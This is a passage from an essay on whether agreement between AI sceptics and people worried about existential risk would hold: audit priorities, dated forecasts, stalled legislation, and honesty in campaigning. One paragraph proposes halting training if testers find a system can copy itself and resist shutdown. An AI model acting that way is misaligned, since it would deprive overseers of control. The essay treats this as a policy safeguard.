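### Whether the agreement would last

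A sceptic and someone worried about existential risk can support the same audit for different reasons, but they may disagree once someone has to decide what the auditors will do. With 100 days to test a system, the sceptic might spend most of them on security flaws and bias, and the worried person on hidden goals. They would then be arguing about priorities, which is a smaller disagreement than the one they started with.

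Shared expectations can also go out of date. The joint essay predicted that in early 2029 the world would probably look much as it did at the time of writing, and that AI would not be able to discover new science on its own. Within a year, AI had solved several famous problems in mathematics. The essay's policies were meant to make sense in any future, so they could still be sound even if its forecast of little change in the next few years may be wrong. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become able to do things Narayanan and Kapoor assume it cannot. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, has discussed why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

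Agreement has not yet produced much law. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, which both sides wanted. They blamed a system in which too many people can block a decision. This may hinder resilience more than it would hinder a halt, because resilience needs many agencies and institutions to act together.

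### Whether the measures would be enough

In the worked example, the worried person gladly accepts the reporting law but still sees a 19 percent chance of catastrophe even with the law in place. Someone with that estimate has good reason to keep asking for stronger measures. Legislators might pass the popular law, feel that they have dealt with AI, and lose interest in doing more. But testers and incident reports might also uncover evidence that makes stronger measures easier to justify. Nobody has shown which is more likely.

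One way to reduce the danger is to write the next step into the law, for example by requiring a company to stop training a system if independent testers find that it can copy itself and resist being switched off. A sceptic who is confident that testers won't find this would expect the condition to be very little burden. A worried person would get a halt in the situation they fear most, if the tests could detect it in time.

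### Whether it conceals what people believe

A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about deepfakes may win a sceptic's support, then lose it when the sceptic discovers the real motive. Critics who already suspect a hidden agenda could then cite this as an example. MIRI argues for speaking about extinction directly partly because of this concern about honesty.

Starting with a present harm is not deceptive in itself. A doctor may advise a patient to stop smoking because of a cough without hiding the risk of cancer. Starting this way becomes misleading when the speaker lets people believe that the present harm is the only reason for a law, especially if the law would do much more than that harm requires. A campaigner can avoid this by saying which harms justify the measure on their own, and adding that they also fear something worse and that many experts disagree. The joint essay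 in Asterisk similarly sets out its authors' differences alongside the policies they agree on, so readers can support the policies without being misled about the dispute.
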